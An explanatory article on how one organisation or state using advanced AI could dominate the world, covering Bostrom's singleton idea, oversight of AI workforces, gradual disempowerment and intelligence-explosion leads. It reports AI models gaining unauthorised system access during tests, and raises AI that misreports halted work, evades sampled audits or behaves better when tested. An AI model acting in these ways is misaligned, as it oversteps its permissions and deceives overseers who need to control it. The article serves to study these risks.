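# Human-machine singletons: how one organisation or state with advanced AI could dominate the world and lock in its values

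## What a human-machine singleton is

A human-machine singleton is a world order in which one organisation or state, consisting of people and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work for them, holds the highest power on Earth and can stop anyone from taking that power away. No such order has ever existed. The idea draws interest because some researchers expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain an overwhelming lead over everyone else. A version of that expectation also appears in politics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a US congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire such AI, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

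### Bostrom's definition

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a political sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where it means a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. An ordinary state is not a singleton even though it taxes and draws borders, because it could fall to a coup or an invasion, and nor is an impregnable fortress whose occupants control nothing outside its walls.

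A singleton's domain extends as far as other agents can reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, if it went on to dominate the world. Bostrom also describes a singleton without a ruler, which could start with a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can check who else does, outsiders do better by joining, so it spreads until everyone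 follows it. If the code is detailed enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards goals, the code and its followers together are the single agency.

This is why "singleton" is a much wider term than "world government", which is only one type. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so lightly that people hardly noticed it. In Bostrom's account, all the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party's sensible precautions leave everyone worse off. The term does not imply that a singleton would be good or bad.

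### The AI that would make one possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Rendall and colleagues instead require AGI to do only most cognitive tasks, but as well as the most competent people. The definition here includes cost because an organisation is unlikely to replace its engineers, officials and soldiers with machines it cannot afford to run in large numbers.

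Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. This might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The loop could involve software alone, or also chip design and manufacturing capacity. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work that AI coding agents now do for AI developers. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

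Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers or users intend. This is difficult because training rewards a system for its behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards.

### A singleton that people direct

A human-machine system is a group of people and machines organised to pursue common aims, in this case an organisation or a state together with the AI that does much of its work. A human-machine singleton is a singleton whose top agency is such a system and in which people still set the aims. Soldiers have worked in "human-machine teams" since the days of mechanical computers for aiming guns, and *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article for a military readership, treats a singleton as the same arrangement at the scale of a nation or a whole civilisation. The AI need not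 be superintelligent, as long as it can make the organisation using it too powerful for anyone else to challenge.

A human-machine singleton differs from an AI that rules for itself in whose aims prevail. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) distinguishes AI with "intent alignment", which reliably does what its operator would approve of, from AI with "value alignment", which serves an impersonal system of values. If an intent-aligned superintelligence takes over the world, the result is what Borretti calls "The World State", and what happens next depends on the operator's character. If a value-aligned one takes over, the AI itself rules everyone, including its makers, and Borretti calls only this outcome "The Singleton". Both outcomes are singletons in Bostrom's wider sense, but only the World State is a human-machine one.

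Control over the AI is therefore important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world with experts who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both groups foresee fast progress and enormous power, but they disagree about whether the operators will be able to keep the AI under control. If the operators cannot, a project that began as a bid for human supremacy ends with an AI in charge, or, as Rendall and colleagues put it, with the AI as the "hierarch".

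A world government formed by treaty gets its power from the consent of states, which each give up some authority but normally keep some say over what it does. The human-machine singleton discussed here is one organisation or state whose lead is so large that it does not need the others' consent. If a treaty body came to rely on AI for administration and policing, and its members could no longer overrule it or leave, it would differ little from a singleton that had begun as a single state.

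### Four hard cases

A regional empire is not a singleton, even if none of its subjects can resist it. Bostrom's remark about space colonies applies on Earth too, because independent neighbours within reach could invade the empire, arm its rebels or outgrow it. Zweibelson observes that in more than forty centuries no empire or ideology has endured or brought all of humanity under one order. An isolated empire is harder to classify because it may have no rivals within reach, although that can change as ships and weapons do. The Inca empire had no comparable rival within reach until the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century, so for a while it came fairly close to being a singleton in its own world.

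If the United States and China left every other country far behind, the world would have two agencies at the top and therefore no singleton. According to the entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a singleton requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which two governments that spy on each other and arm against each other do not do. They could become a singleton by merging their decisions in a way that neither could undo. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable states to make binding commitments. If two powers gave machines the job of enforcing a permanent pact, and neither side could override the machines, the two would together form a singleton by agreement.

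The US military's dependence on Anthropic in 2026 was a small version of the case where every army depends on one company's AI. In February the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the military's classified networks, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the armed forces were struggling to remove them from mission-critical systems. But this dependence did not amount to supremacy. The Pentagon made deals with rival suppliers, and in September a federal appeals court let the exclusion from military contracts stand, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

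The same test applies if the dependence becomes worldwide. As long as governments can seize the company's data centres, arrest its managers or switch to a competitor, it is a very important supplier. If its systems could defeat every such attempt, and the company could then make governments obey, it would be the top agency whatever its legal status. Dependence can also grow without putting anyone in charge. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes an "ecosystem" of interdependent AI systems that nobody rules, but that people cannot shut down because they depend on it, as they do on the power grid.

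The hardest case to classify is a hegemon that other states could still destroy with nuclear weapons. It might win any conventional war and dictate the terms of world trade, but it could not prevent this threat to its existence, so it lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers. It probably also lacks much of the second, since a state that can retaliate can refuse orders. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than being able to threaten it with destruction, and may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so whether either could become a singleton depends heavily on whether AI could disarm the other. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall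 and colleagues, expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

This last case also shows a weakness in the definition. Bostrom writes of preventing "any threats", which, read literally, would exclude every government, because none can rule out all conspiracies forever. A more usable standard is that no rival, inside or outside, has a realistic chance of destroying or displacing the top agency. Some cases would still be unclear under this standard, and a nuclear-armed world with one dominant power could remain one of them for a long time.

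### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought this was more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no date, and "singleton" is a broad enough term to include a democratic federation, a universal moral code or a conquering state, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think a human-machine singleton is very unlikely.

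One of his reasons is that people have organised themselves on increasingly large scales. They once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continued, it would eventually put one organisation at the top.

In *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the political scientists Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) report that over 5,000 years the world's population grew from 10 million to 8 billion, while the number of separate tribes and states fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred. Because a simple count treats Monaco and China alike, they use an "effective number", which researchers also use for political parties. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the states' shares of the world's land or people, the effective number is N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …). For example, if one state had half the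 world's land and ten others had a twentieth each, the effective number would be about 3.6.

A later chapter of the same book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, finds that this number has fallen exponentially, so its logarithm falls along a roughly straight line. Extending the line until N reaches one puts a single world state at around the year 3700 measured by area, 5000 measured by population, or about 4600 when the calculation also includes the growth of the largest states. An earlier article by Taagepera, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, put the date at around 4000. These dates are a poor guide to timing because they shift by centuries with the choice of measure, and the chapter itself warns that "projections are not predictions". The number and size of states vary widely around the trend and have often changed greatly within a single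 century.

Over the most recent century, the trend reversed and the world split into more states. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 members today, according to its library's *UN Member States on the Record*. Some of the newcomers were old states that joined late, but many formed when empires and federations broke up. Global bodies can also lose support. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026).

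In defence of the trend, *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of cities and empires since the Bronze Age, attributes the recent rise in the number of small states to decolonisation, which has masked a continuing movement towards larger leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and towards international organisations. This is only partly convincing. Each leading power was larger than the last, but the Dutch and the British both lost their place, and a singleton is a power that cannot lose its place. An international organisation that its strongest member can leave by memorandum does not stand above that member. Even if the trend is sound, a date two thousand years away is almost no guide to the coming decades.

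The case that AI could produce a singleton has to rest on Bostrom's other argument, which is about technology. An agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (making materials and machines molecule by molecule), could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would also help a singleton to form, but that wider use of cryptography could hinder one that relies on strong central control.

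### The argument in four steps

Applied to an organisation of people and AI, and carried through to its long-term consequences, the argument runs as follows:

1. One human-machine system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world completely.
2. It uses that advantage to dominate.
3. It is then able to keep its values fixed for a very long time.
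4. It does so.

Each step requires the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of these probabilities is 80 per cent, the conclusion is about 41 per cent likely, and if each is 50 per cent, it is about 6 per cent likely.

People doubt different steps. Some of the experts whom Amadori and colleagues survey reject the first, because they expect AI to replace much human labour without overturning the balance of power. The first step also doesn't guarantee the second, since a country with a winning lead might offer its rivals a settlement and let them govern themselves. On the third, Bostrom suggested that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable" by preventing challenges from within.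 But a regime that nobody can remove may still change its values. The fourth step depends on the rulers' choice, since they might prefer to leave their values open to revision even if they could fix them for good.

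## When people and machines act as one agent

The four-step argument assumes that an organisation and its AI act as a single agent, which can hold an advantage, use it and have values to preserve. It also assumes that people direct this agent. Both assumptions could be wrong. Parts of an organisation often work against each other, and leaders who approve whatever a machine recommends may have little control over what the organisation does.

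### From symbiosis to singleton

The idea of people and computers as close partners goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, took his model from the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. In 1957 he had tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements to a common form. He wanted computers to take over this work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very unlikely situations that no program covered.

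Licklider did not expect this division of labour to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. The partnership would fill the interim, which could last 10 years or 500. He also described some existing systems as "humanly extended machines". Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the people in them were there "more to help than to be helped", doing the jobs that machines could not yet do.

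In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their tools as one system. Someone writing a memo has to plan, compose, type and distribute it, partly in their head and partly with equipment. The system also needs what Engelbart called an "executive capability" to use these abilities in the right order. He thought that the intelligence of such a system came from how its parts were organised more than from any one part, and he assumed that human purposes governed the whole. His framework offers a way to judge who directs an organisation that uses AI. A minister who decides what to investigate, whom to ask and when to stop has the executive capability even if machines do all the research, but the AI has it if it makes those choices and the minister only signs the result.

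*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), the companion article to *The Singleton Paradox*, sorts military teams by the person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A person is "in the loop" if the machine does nothing significant without human approval, as when a weapon aims itself and its operator decides whether to fire. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself in most cases. For example, a defence system might shoot down rockets immediately but wait for a human decision if it detects an aircraft. A person "behind the loop" has been replaced by the machine and can at most react to what it has done. Finally, all of humanity could be "under the loop" of a singleton that makes every essential decision.

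Zweibelson sees a paradox in this last stage, because a state would build such a system for its security and then lose control of that security to it. He expects an arms race in which governments hand over control because they fear a rival's machine will reach this stage first. He also worries about nuclear deterrence, which has so far relied on people on both sides sharing a human outlook on survival. If one nuclear power put an AI in charge of its defence policy, the others might no longer trust deterrence to hold.

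The step from "behind the loop" to "under the loop" is much larger than the earlier ones. A government can leave missile defence and many other tasks to machines while still choosing which tasks to hand over. Zweibelson reaches the final stage by adding a superintelligence that no lesser mind could confine. This fear may be reasonable, but it depends on how capable the AI is, because delegation alone does not lead to that stage.

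### What makes an organisation one agent

An organisation acts as one agent to the extent that its members pursue shared aims, it can settle their disputes, and its parts carry out its decisions. A well-run army meets these conditions better than a coalition government, which meets them better than a crowd.

A group can act as one agent even when its members disagree. A parliament with hundreds of conflicting opinions can still pass one law, which the courts then apply to the losing side as well. Zweibelson, however, writes that there is no singleton where people exercise different judgements or can change direction outside the central authority's vision. Taken strictly, this would exclude the democratic world republic that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

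But voting does not always produce a coherent agent. Suppose three ministers vote on whether a rival is rearming, whether rearmament would justify sanctions, and whether to impose sanctions. One minister believes both premises and votes for sanctions. Another believes only that the rival is rearming, and the third believes only that rearmament would justify sanctions, so both vote against sanctions. By two votes to one, the cabinet has decided that the rival is rearming, that rearmament would justify sanctions, and that there should be no sanctions. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The cabinet's decisions are inconsistent even though each minister's views are consistent. To act on a single view, the cabinet needs another rule, such as letting the prime minister decide.

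AI workers change all three conditions. Human officials have their own careers, friendships and politics, so organisations spend heavily on supervision and promotion to keep them roughly in line. Ten thousand copies of one AI model have the same training and can receive the same instructions, so they may agree with one another much more than people do. But they could all agree on something their leaders do not want. If training has given the model a slightly wrong aim, every copy has it, whereas the mistakes and private agendas of 10,000 officials partly cancel out.

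AI agents could also settle disputes faster. Two departments that disagree about a forecast may need weeks of meetings, while two agents can exchange all their data almost at once. But ministers often first learn that a policy has a problem from a quarrel between departments. If the agents resolve every disagreement before anyone sees it, the organisation becomes more unified, though its leaders know less about it.

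Officials delay or misunderstand orders, leak information and resign. AI agents can work around the clock, and leaders can add more of them by buying computing power. But officials' reluctance to carry out orders is sometimes a useful check on a leader, and an AI loyal to that leader would remove it.

### A large ministry and a small one

Two hypothetical ministries illustrate the trade-offs. One has 10,000 officials, while in the other, 20 people direct 10,000 AI agents that do the same work.

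If each manager in the large ministry supervises about ten people, the ministry needs five levels, and an instruction from the top passes through four handovers. If each handover preserves 95 per cent of what the minister meant, about 81 per cent reaches the bottom (0.95⁴). In the small ministry, the minister talks to a colleague, who instructs the agents, so there are only two handovers and about 90 per cent reaches the agents.

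Agents in the small ministry get much less supervision. Each person is responsible for 500 agents, which leaves just under a minute per agent in an eight-hour day. If each agent were ten times as productive as an official, the person would have that minute to check what ten officials would produce in a day.

The 20 people could check a random sample instead, as auditors do. If the ministry makes 100,000 decisions a day and each person examines 50, they see 1 per cent of them. This is enough to catch common faults, since a fault in one decision in 100 would appear about ten times in the first day's sample. But a fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would appear in the sample only about once in 100 days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Sampling also works badly against faults that are visible only across many decisions, or against an AI that can tell which decisions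 people are likely to check.

The small ministry is also better at keeping secrets. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 500 officials, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1 per cent. With 20 officials, it is about 82 per cent, provided that the AI agents don't expose it either.

By these measures, the small ministry acts more like one agent. It follows its leaders' decisions more closely but gives them fewer chances to discover that a decision was wrong.

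### Whether people still improve the results

An AI-run ministry would have a practical reason to keep people involved if they improved its decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for such an effect in 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, using a method they registered in advance. Each of the 370 effect sizes they collected compared a human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, so a combination that outperformed an unaided person still counted as a loss if it did worse than the AI alone.

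On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random result from the combination would beat a random result from the better partner about 44 per cent of the time.

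Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI alone, and in tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place. When the AI alone was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the AI in them was much weaker than today's. But if this pattern still holds, adding a person will make the results worse in more and more tasks as AI improves.

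Later evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI systems were significantly more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of error, which cancelled out. Accuracy improved whether an AI was added to a group of people or people were added to a group of AIs.

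These findings are compatible. Someone who sees an AI's advice and then decides may throw away good advice, whereas a group that pools separate judgements can benefit even from its weaker members. How much it benefits depends on how accurate the members are and how far they make the same mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a number without systematic bias. Let s_H and s_A be the standard deviations of their errors, and r the correlation between those errors. The most accurate weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if

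r < s_A / s_H.

If a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best combination of their estimates gives each half the weight and halves the average squared error. If the person's typical error is ten times the AI's, the person gets about 1 per cent of the weight, or none if the correlation between their errors is above 0.1. People can therefore remain useful for a while after AI becomes more accurate than they are, but this is a weak reason to leave them in charge, because their contribution shrinks as the AI improves.

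A machine does not need to copy expert intuition to outperform it. Computers overtook chess masters, even though the masters could not fully explain their intuitions. Some military thinkers still use intuition to defend human control. They argue that expert intuition is quick and apparently accurate, and experts cannot explain how it works, so it seems unwise to give key choices to a machine. An article in War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, sets out this view before questioning it.

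The better argument for human authority is that people's interests are at stake. Citizens have a claim to choose their government's aims even if a machine would forecast the effects of each policy more accurately than they would.

### How human control could become nominal

Leaders can keep the formal right to decide while losing any real ability to decide differently. Speed is one cause. Licklider imagined someone trying to direct a battle with a computer of his own day. The person would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and get the answer the following week, after the battle was over. The calculation would take less than a minute. Most of the delay came from the slow exchange between person and machine, so Licklider wanted to couple the two much more closely. Now people are often the slow part. Hypersonic missiles and large drone swarms could overwhelm a human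 operator, and a commander who insists on approving each shot may lose.

Dependence on advice is harder to notice. Leaders of a very large AI workforce would learn what it was doing mostly from AI summaries, and would probably ask other AI systems to check them. A minister who picks one of three options offered by an AI has made a real choice, but the AI has ruled out everything else. The minister might reject all three, but would then need the knowledge to think of a fourth and staff who could judge whether it was feasible.

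*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole societies in this way without any AI trying to seize power. Economies and states serve human interests, it argues, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human labour and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, national income would no longer go mainly to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

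Several pressures encourage organisations to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets its AI act alone. AI workers are easy to copy, while people take years to train and are subject to wage laws and payroll taxes that do not apply to machines. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them learn it, which makes the AI more necessary. The changes can also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion. People might grow richer while steadily losing influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

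*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for important work, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

For a human-machine singleton, a more important objection is that much of the pressure to remove human oversight comes from competition. A state racing its rivals might have to remove oversight to keep up, but a state with no rivals could make its AI wait a month for a human decision without fear of invasion or bankruptcy. So the danger to human control may be greatest while the singleton is still forming.

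By the time the singleton had won the race, few of its officials might know how to run anything without AI, and the institutions that once checked the AI's work might have closed. Winning would not automatically restore those skills or institutions. Competition could also continue inside the singleton, between departments that want better results or officials who want promotion. Its leaders would be free to slow down, but they would need to see a reason to, and they would get most of their information from the AI.

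### Choosing the ends and delegating the means

Defenders of delegation can reply that people do not need to understand or approve every action to stay in charge. A patient who knows nothing about surgery still decides whether to have the operation. Similarly, a singleton's leaders could choose its ends and leave the means to AI. The speed and volume of decisions would then matter much less, because major choices about ends are rare. Leaders could, for instance, debate for years whether to let a conquered country govern itself while machines ran the railways.

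This is a good reply to the claim that delegation must end in surrender. But ends and means are hard to separate. "Keep the country safe" could mean negotiating with a rival, deterring it or disarming it by force, and whoever chooses between these also decides how much the rival's people matter. Leaders can reserve some choices for themselves and forbid certain methods, but they cannot foresee every case. They also often work out what they want only after learning what they would have to give up for each option. If the AI estimates this for them, it influences the ends as well.

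Patients also have some protection because they can ask another doctor, compare hospitals' death rates or sue. A singleton's leaders would need similar checks that did not all rely on the same AI. They would also need to be able to change the system's behaviour when they changed their minds, and to see that it had changed. If they order a programme stopped and the system reports that it has stopped while it is still running, they have lost control of it without knowing.

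Recent incidents show that an AI can accept a human goal and still pursue it by means that nobody wanted. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models do not seem to have had a rival goal of their own, but an AI that pursued a government's goals in the same way could do enormous harm while remaining, in a sense, obedient.

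Before relying on the division between ends and means, leaders would therefore want strong evidence that their AI was aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a leading developer tries to provide it. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, a small case of people taking advice from an AI about whether to trust it. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low"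 in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

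The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

The limited capability of current AI is reassuring, but a human-machine singleton would not have that reassurance, because it would need AI powerful enough to overcome every rival. The reassurance may already be weakening. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Leaders who took over the world with much stronger systems would have to know that those systems shared their aims. In 2026, a leading developer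 could not yet show this for the models it already had.

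## How a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage

The first step of the argument is that one human-machine system gains an overwhelming lead. At the end of 2026, the leading AI developers seem to be only months apart, and a lead that short has never been enough to conquer the world. But if AI began to improve very quickly, the leader might achieve so much in three months that its rivals could no longer resist it. Whether this could happen depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement the leader can keep to itself.

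### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom first defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one large enough to achieve complete world domination. This is much more than being ahead, since a company can have the best product for years without coming close to that level of advantage.

A monopoly is not enough to give a company a decisive advantage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but it still has to obey export controls that cost it sales. Military superiority comes closer to a decisive advantage, but it can also fall short. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. It is doubtful that even a ruthless American government could have conquered the world in those years, though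 some people think it could have. The early bombs were few, and the Soviet Union had just defeated Germany despite losing a large part of its territory and army.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on when it is held. According to the EA Forum, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So no fixed level of AI brings world domination within reach. It depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone who could resist, and nobody knows how large that lead would have to be.

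### How a few months could become a large gap

A toy example shows why speed matters. Two developers improve their AI along the same path, but one is three months behind. "Capability" is an invented number that could stand for how much research a developer's AI does in a day.

If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months gives the leader L/T extra doublings, so it is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival.

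Growth could also speed up. Suppose that the next doubling of capability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings would then fit into 12 months, after which capability would be infinite. That is impossible, so growth has to slow down before the 12 months are over. Until it does, capability is inversely proportional to the time left. When the leader has d months left, a rival L months behind has d + L, so the leader's capability is (d + L)/d times its rival's.

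With a lead of three months, the two formulas give these results:

| Growth | Leader's capability divided by its rival's |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 1.19 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 2 |
| Doubling every half month | 64 |
| Accelerating, 12 months before the limit date | 1.25 |
| Accelerating, 1 month before the limit date | 4 |
| Accelerating, 0.1 months before the limit date | 31 |

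The rival is exactly three months behind in every row, but the gap in capability grows because progress speeds up.

The largest gaps would not last long. Suppose the leader's growth stops when it has 0.1 months left, while the rival continues on the same path and reaches the leader's level three months later. The leader keeps at least ten times its rival's capability for about two months, and then its advantage quickly disappears. Wu (2022), in a student dissertation titled *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that a leader able to hack into a rival's AI would still need time to take control of it, during which the rival could find a defence. Two months may be plenty of time to attack computer networks, but it is very little time to build a missile defence, even if the design is ready.

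The ratio also applies only to what the example calls capability. A leader whose AI does 64 times as much research does not have 64 times as many weapons, and may not even make 64 times as many discoveries, since some research has to wait for experiments.

### When AI research would feed on itself

The most likely cause of such fast growth would be the automation of AI research. Developers improve their AI by using more chips and better software, which here means algorithms, training methods and data. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that comes from better software alone, without more chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether one could happen.

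Better AI software lets the same chips do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Otherwise it slows down, even if AI does all the research.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure the returns to software research by r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling in quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does is proportional to the quality of its software, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

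With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last, so the doubling time halves every three doublings. With r = 0.75, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing and the explosion ends.

Even with r = 1.5, a short lead would take a while to become large. If the next doubling takes six months, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.3 times as good as its rival's. After six doublings, about 22 months later, it is 2.8 times as good. After 12 doublings, the leader's software is 4,096 times as good as it was at the start and 19 times as good as its rival's. The leader would not get that far ahead if software reached its limits first.

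Davidson and Houlden's model includes the distance to those limits, the initial boost from automation, and the diminishing returns from having many AI researchers work in parallel. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. A three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old pace if AI advanced three years' worth per year, and two and a half years if it advanced ten.

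A nine-month lead would probably not be decisive. OpenAI was up to a year ahead of its competitors with GPT-4 in 2023, and this brought it customers but no power over other countries. However, a nine-month lead might matter more after AI reaches human level than before, and a lead of two and a half years might matter a great deal more.

The value of r is hard to estimate. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But developers had more chips every year while they made those improvements, so it is difficult to know how much of the progress came from researchers' ideas and how much from the extra experiments they could run.

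Experiments are also one of the two main bottlenecks that Eth and Davidson consider. Researchers often need a lot of computing power to find out whether a new algorithm works, and training a new system from scratch takes months. Such delays can matter even if they are a small part of the process today. If experiments take up 30 per cent of a project's time, and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes only 3.3 times as fast.

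Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could speed up along with everything else. This is convincing for experiments that work on small models, but less so for anything researchers can learn only from the largest models, because developers tend to make those as large as their chips allow.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that chips are already scarce. New security restrictions cut the computing power going to some experiments on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers quickly used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power for other work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company expects computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

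AI could also help make more and better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, treat chip technology and chip production as two further feedback loops. These loops are less likely to give one organisation a secret lead, because a company can run the software loop inside its own data centres, but chips come from a long chain of specialised firms that usually also sell to its rivals.

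A rival can also offset a lead in software by using more chips. If software efficiency doubles every three months, a rival three months behind can match the leader by using twice as many chips.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. He argued that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees even though their brains are built on much the same plan, so a few insights into the design of minds might bring an enormous gain. An AI could then use its intelligence to redesign itself, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

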